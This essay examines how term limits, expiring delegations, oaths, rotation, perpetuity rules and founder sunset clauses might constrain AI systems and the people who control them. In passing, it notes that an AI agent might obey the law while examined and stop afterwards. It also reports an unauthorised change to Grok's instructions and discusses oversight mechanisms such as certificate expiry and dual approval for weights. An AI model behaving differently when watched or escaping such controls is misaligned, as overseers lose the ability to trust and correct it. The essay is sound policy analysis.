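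A term limit makes even a popular president leave on a known date. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) calls this a precommitment, because citizens give up in advance the chance to keep a leader they may later want.

Most presidents comply with term limits. Many countries adopted or restored these limits in the late twentieth century, and McKie's *Presidential Term Limit Contravention* (2019) counts 221 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia who then reached theirs, of whom thirty per cent tried to stay in office. McKie's *Comparative Continuismo*, an earlier version of the research, reports that only a minority of attempts failed.

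*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examines 234 cases since 2000 in which a president's final term was due to end. It lists 60 attempts to evade the limit, or 26 per cent, although its text puts the share at about a third. Forty attempts succeeded, so roughly five presidents in six gave up power on time.

Term limits may not be the only cause of this. McKie found that the best predictor of how presidents respond to term limits is how competitive their country's elections have been. Competition had been weakest for presidents who managed to stay past their limits, stronger for those who tried and failed, and strongest for those who never tried. The limits therefore work best on leaders who might have lost the next election anyway, and worst on entrenched rulers, who would gain the most from not ageing.

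None of the presidents in Versteeg and colleagues' data simply ignored the constitution. They used it:

| Main method | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Asking courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Installing a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 100% |

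All 16 attempts to abolish the limit by amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add a term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this difference comes more from the presidents than from the proposals, since a president who can get the limit abolished has no reason to ask for just one more term. In 2015 Rwanda passed an amendment that could keep Paul Kagame in office until 2034, although it limits later presidents to ten years. El Salvador's legislature abolished the presidential term limit on 31 July 2025, without debate, according to International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025).

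Some constitutions try to prevent this. Under Zimbabwe's, an amendment extending a president's time in office cannot benefit anyone who already holds the post. In July 2026 Emmerson Mnangagwa, whom the army had brought to power in 2017, signed a law lengthening presidential terms from five years to seven. The law keeps him in office until 2030 and ends the election of presidents by popular vote, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term* (2026), a report by Human Rights Watch. Opponents challenged it in court. One of their lawyers, quoted in allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026), said parliament's lawyers argued that the word "notwithstanding" in the new law overrode the safeguard. The Constitutional Court heard the case on 18 November and has yet to rule.

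The record of courts in other countries gives Mnangagwa's opponents little reason for optimism. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court that had stopped a leader's attempt to evade term limits, Colombia's in 2010, and courts had helped in 30 per cent of the successful attempts. Mass protest worked much better. In Burkina Faso in 2014, crowds set fire to the parliament building on the day legislators were due to vote on letting Blaise Compaoré run again, and he fled after 27 years in power. But such protests succeed partly because soldiers can refuse to shoot. A ruler with obedient AI forces would not face that risk, so automation could remove the best-tested means of enforcing a term limit.

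A weaker rule might meet less resistance. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that presidents are more likely to obey a ban on consecutive terms than a permanent ban on returning to office, because they can hope to return, and that their opponents can grow stronger while they are away. Russia had such a rule in 2008, but Vladimir Putin made Dmitry Medvedev president, ran the country as prime minister and returned to the presidency four years later.

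A strong rule can also discourage a leader from trying to stay in office. In August 2026 Donald Trump said he would love to run for a third term but acknowledged that the constitution prevents it, according to Rediff's *I'd love to run for 3rd term but* (2026). Three-quarters of the states would have to approve a change to that rule, and his opponents control many of them.

Presidents who get around a term limit often fail to abolish it for good. GIGA, a German research institute, counts about 60 approved reforms of term limits in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa since the late 1990s, and later governments have often reopened the question. Cassani, a political scientist at the University of Milan, finds that African limits have gradually become more resilient. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, part of the US Defense Department, is more pessimistic, and counts 14 African countries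 whose leaders have stayed beyond two terms by evading limits.

### Delegations that expire

The nearest equivalent for AI would be a delegation that ends on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The US Constitution has a similar rule, which forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. The framers feared a permanent army under one man's control, and the rule made each newly elected House of Representatives decide whether to keep paying for the army.

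Whether an AI system's authority continues or expires by default can greatly affect how likely it is to end. Suppose a president and two houses of a legislature must all agree to pass a law, and each independently has an even chance of wanting to keep the system. If the authority continues until a law repeals it, all three must want to end it, which has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. If the authority expires unless a new law renews it, any one of the three can end it by refusing to renew it, and the probability that it ends rises to 87.5 per cent.

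Legislatures often renew expiring powers out of habit or necessity. Section 702 of America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, dates from 2008. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, despite repeated complaints about searches for Americans' messages. A legislature would find it even harder to refuse renewal to an AI system that ran the tax office if no people knew how to collect taxes without it.

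An expiry date that exists only on paper might also fail to stop an AI system. An army eventually stops working if nobody pays the soldiers, but an AI system runs for as long as it has chips and electricity. Engineers could enforce the date with digital certificates like those that websites use. A website's certificate proves its identity to a browser, which warns users if the certificate has expired. Since March 2026, new certificates have lasted for at most 200 days, and the maximum is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. Military robots could be built to reject any order without a current certificate from the legislature.

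This would protect the legislature only while nobody else could rewrite the robots' software. It would also give a foreign enemy a reason to disrupt the renewal vote, so a short grace period would be sensible.

US policy contains a weaker version of the idea. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI that does not meet minimum safeguards, including human oversight. But a system that meets them has no expiry date, and agencies can grant waivers. The president's own budget office oversees the policy, so the policy could restrain an official more easily than it could restrain the president. Congress would be better able to enforce an expiry date against him by refusing to fund the system, as long as he still needed its money.

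### Oaths and law-following AI

On 2 August 1934, the day President Paul von Hindenburg died, German soldiers began swearing unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. After the war, many officers cited this oath to explain why they had not turned against him. American officers swear to support the constitution, so their duty to obey a president ends when that president leaves office. Nobody can measure how much such an oath changes behaviour, and a leader can weaken it by promoting officers who are loyal to him personally.

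*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI agents. Developers would design agents to obey the law even when the people giving them orders wanted them to break it. The law would impose duties on the agents directly, without giving them the rights of a legal person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI agents obey the law before entrusting them with public power.

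Such agents would make some successions simpler. If a defeated president ordered them to arrest the winner of the election, they would refuse, and at the end of his term they would start taking orders from the winner.

The record of term limits suggests that law-following AI agents would not stop a leader who has a legal argument for staying. Versteeg and colleagues cite nine leaders between 1870 and 1993 who ignored the limit outright, and such agents could have refused to serve them. But the presidents who have overstayed since 2000 all had some legal argument. AI soldiers that followed the law would have kept obeying Kagame, and in Zimbabwe they would have had to decide what "notwithstanding" meant. If they deferred to the courts, a ruler would only need to control the judges. Law-following AI would make it harder to seize power by openly breaking the law, but it would also give rulers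 more reason to seek control of the law.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks the proposal is legally feasible, because legal systems already impose duties on some bodies that are not full legal persons. She has doubts about the technology, because an agent might obey the law while being examined and stop later.

The proposal is still at an early stage. More than 40 scholars met to discuss it in August 2025, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus. The closest official text to it may be the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies developers should consider when they assess a model's risks. However, the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military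 or national security purposes, which would matter most in a coup.

Anthropic also asks Claude, in its constitution, to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, but the company enforces that document itself. To restrain a head of state, others would have to enforce such a rule before he got the system. A legislature could refuse to buy AI soldiers until independent testers had tried to make them break the law. Once the soldiers were in service, a court could declare an order illegal, but it would depend on those same soldiers to obey the ruling.

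### Retirement ages and rotation

A retirement age forces turnover without anyone having to judge whether a particular person is still fit for the job. The Catholic Church asks bishops to offer their resignation at 75. Since 1971, cardinals have lost their vote in papal elections at 80. Most US generals and admirals must retire by 64, although the president can let some of the most senior stay until 68.

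These rules work well on people who have a superior. The pope can decline a bishop's resignation, as Francis did for several years with Seán O'Malley of Boston, who stayed until he was 80. No rule makes the pope retire. The age limit for cardinals also helped Paul VI, who was 73 when he introduced it, by taking the vote from about two dozen older cardinals, including Alfredo Ottaviani, a leading critic of the church's recent reforms. A retirement age can therefore increase the power of whoever is exempt from it.

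Rulers rotate military officers for a similar reason. A general who commands the same troops for many years may win their personal loyalty and use it in a coup. In December 1973 Mao made the commanders of eight of China's 11 military regions exchange posts, and let them take only a few staff with them. One of them, Xu Shiyou, had commanded the Nanjing region since the 1950s. None of the commanders rebelled, but they may never have planned to.

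Rotation can badly damage an army. In the early years of Iraq's war with Iran, Saddam Hussein moved or dismissed commanders partly to stop them from becoming popular. After serious defeats in 1986, he gave capable generals more freedom and let them stay longer. In April 1988 they took less than two days to recapture the Faw peninsula, which Iraq had lost two years earlier. Better equipment and Iranian exhaustion also helped.

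Senior officers can escape rotation if they are powerful enough to influence the government. In November 2024, Pakistan's parliament lengthened the terms of the country's military chiefs from three years to five. A year later, it amended the constitution to put the army chief, Asim Munir, over all three services and give him lifelong immunity from prosecution.

Replacing AI systems on a schedule would add little, because developers already keep few models in service for more than two years. Rotating the people who can change a government's AI would be more useful, so that no engineer or security chief could control it for decades. Rotation would also expose secret changes if each new team had to examine the last team's work. American bank regulators similarly recommend that staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks away each year, since a colleague who covers for them may notice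 fraud.

Compulsory leave could apply to AI systems too. A tax office might switch off its AI for two weeks a year and assess returns with human staff and simpler software. If the office could not cope, the legislature would learn that before the next renewal vote. The US Navy took a similar precaution around 2015, when it resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.

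European banks already have a version of this duty. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, financial firms must plan how they would leave the technology suppliers their most important work depends on. They must also test at least once a year whether they could keep operating through a serious disruption. The act covers AI only as one kind of technology, and a firm could meet the exit requirement by planning to switch to another supplier's AI, which would not preserve any human skill.

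Financial supervisors can punish a bank that fails to comply, but nobody has comparable power over a president who cancels the annual test of his own security service. A legislature might make the test a condition of funding, and an independent auditor could publish the results. Because the test would involve thousands of officials, it would at least be hard to cancel in secret.

### Limits on control after death

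The rule against perpetuities limits how long a dead person can control who gets property. Under the classic form of the rule, which English judges began developing in 1682, a gift is valid only if the question of who will receive it is certain to be settled within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift was made.

Suppose a woman leaves her house to her son Ben for life, and then to those of Ben's children who reach 25. Ben might have another child after his mother's death, and he and everyone else alive when she died might die when that child was two. It would then take another 23 years to find out whether the child reached 25. Because this could happen, the gift to Ben's children fails from the start, even if Ben is 80 and plans to have no more. If his mother had written 21 instead of 25, the gift would have been valid, because any child of Ben's who reaches 21 will do so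 within 21 years of his death, plus the length of a pregnancy if the child is born after he dies.

The rule gave founders about a century, and lawyers learned to use all of it. Almost anyone's life could serve as the measure, so they wrote trusts to last until 20 years after the death of the last descendant of Queen Victoria who was alive when the trust began. In the 1920s an English court upheld such a clause even though about 120 of her descendants were alive. The rule was also so complicated that ordinary wills could break it by accident. England has since adopted a fixed limit of 125 years for most new trusts.

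Many US states have gone further, abolishing the rule or greatly extending the period. South Dakota abolished it in 1983. Three years later, Congress began taxing wealth that skips a generation but exempted a certain amount, and whatever an exempt trust earned could escape the tax for as long as the trust lasted. This made very long trusts, known as dynasty trusts, much more attractive. States competed for the business, and Florida now allows trusts to last 1,000 years. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion had moved to states that had abolished the rule.

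The exemption is now $15 million per person. If a trust of that size earned 3 per cent a year above inflation and paid nothing out, it would be worth about $5.5 billion in today's money after 200 years (15 million × 1.03²⁰⁰). Most trusts will grow much less, because descendants multiply and want to spend the money. But a founder can now fund an institution for centuries without making it a charity.

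An AI system could keep a dynasty trust closer to its founder's wishes than a series of human trustees would. The counterpart of the old rule would end an AI trustee's authority over a dead person's property after, say, 21 years. The living beneficiaries or a court could then decide whether to renew it.

The traditional rule would work badly here if it counted AI systems as lives, since a stored copy might never die. In a 1932 case about money left to look after greyhounds, an Irish judge said that the lives had to be human. But if humans stopped ageing, a limit measured in human lives would also restrict little, while England's fixed limit of 125 years would still work.

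An AI system cannot itself be a trustee today, because a trustee has to be a legal person. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids recognising AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors. But these bans on legal personhood do not prohibit a founder from appointing a human trustee or a trust company and instructing them to follow an AI system's decisions.

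Courts could enforce a time limit on such instructions fairly easily, because a trust can't resist a court order by force and beneficiaries who want the money have a good reason to sue. The greater danger is that founders would move their money to a state with no limit, as they did with dynasty trusts.

### Founders who cannot be outvoted

The founders of many technology companies avoid removal by holding shares with extra votes. If each of a founder's shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carry one, the founder can outvote all the others with only 9.1 per cent of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta with less than 15 per cent of its shares.

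This can let a founder pursue a long-term plan that impatient investors would block. It can also keep a founder in control after he is no longer able to run the company well. Sumner Redstone controlled about 80 per cent of the votes at the media company Viacom. In 2016, when he was 93 and could barely speak, his relatives and executives fought in court over whether he was still competent to make decisions.

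Some companies adopt a sunset clause, which converts a founder's extra-vote shares into ordinary ones after a fixed time or when the founder dies. Groupon's extra-vote shares lasted five years, until 2016. Snap's founders would lose their extra votes nine months after death. Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared 157 companies that had gone public with unequal voting rights. Seven or more years later, investors valued those without a sunset clause significantly less than those with one. Founders who accept a time limit may differ in other ways, so the clause may not explain the whole gap.

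Most founders can choose not to adopt a sunset clause. In 2016 Facebook (now Meta) proposed a new class of shares that would have let Zuckerberg sell stock without losing control. The proposal included a promise that his extra votes would end if he stopped leading the company. After investors sued over the new shares, the company dropped the plan, including the promise.

At an AI company, a founder who controls the votes may also control how millions of copies of a model behave. A sunset clause would eventually end that control, but a single secret change to the model could do a lot of harm before then. A better safeguard would be to divide authority so that nobody could retrain an important model or rewrite its instructions alone.

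In May 2025 Grok, the model built by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and promised to stop employees from doing so without a review. The same month, Anthropic announced that it would require two people to approve access to the weights of its most capable model. Both measures protect a company from its employees, but they would be much less useful against a chief executive who could dismiss the people whose approval they require.

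California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for protecting unreleased models from unauthorised changes, including changes made by insiders. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law lets companies decide who may authorise a change, so a founder could reserve that power for himself.

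When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that its nonprofit foundation would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee of the foundation can also halt the release of a model. The attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI broke these commitments. But they would first have to find out about a secret change, probably from an employee, and an AI company may come to have fewer employees.

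### The case against forcing people out

A fixed rule removes good leaders as well as bad ones, and it changes how leaders behave before they go. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied Brazilian towns that the federal government had chosen by lottery for an audit. Mayors who could run for another term stole or misused 27 per cent less money than mayors who could not. A leader who cannot stay in office has less reason to please voters, and little reason to start a project that a successor will finish.

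Forced turnover can also shift power to unelected officials. Several US states limited the terms of their legislators in the 1990s, and researchers found that governors and officials gained influence because inexperienced legislators relied on them. AI could make this much worse. If ministers had to leave after four years but the AI system that advised them stayed for 20, the system would hold far more information about the government than any of them had. A country that relied heavily on AI would need to limit its AI systems' authority as well as its ministers' terms.

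A fixed replacement date for an AI system would have drawbacks too, because engineers might have to replace a model they had tested for ten years with one that had hidden faults. This is a good reason to make the system's authority expire unless the legislature renews it, instead of banning renewal. The legislature could then keep a reliable system, and would only have to show that it had considered replacing it.

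Rulers often defend a longer stay in office by promising stability, as Zimbabwe's ruling party did when it proposed keeping Mnangagwa. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limits for African Leaders Linked to Stability* reports that a third of the 18 African countries without term limits were facing armed conflict, compared with two of the 21 that had upheld them. The comparison makes the promise of stability harder to believe, but it cannot show that the limits kept the peace, because war may help rulers to abolish them.

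The argument for stability is stronger for rights. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, because its drafters had seen Hitler dismantle a republic largely through legal means. Few people would want those protections to expire every two years. An AI system's refusal to help rig an election might also deserve to be permanent.

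But people have also tried to entrench injustice. In March 1861 the US Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. If an AI system had enforced it, later generations might have had no peaceful way to end slavery. Permanent rules can also fail to protect what they were meant to. The constitution of Honduras prohibited any change to its one-term presidential limit, but in 2015 the supreme court set the limit aside, and Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later.

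Sweden's parliament must normally approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so voters can replace the legislators before the final vote. The same procedure could apply to the core instructions of a government's AI. This would prevent any president from rewriting the instructions alone and any founder from making them permanent. Correcting a dangerous mistake in the instructions might take years, however, so officials would need the power to switch the system off at once and enough trained people to do its work until the second vote.
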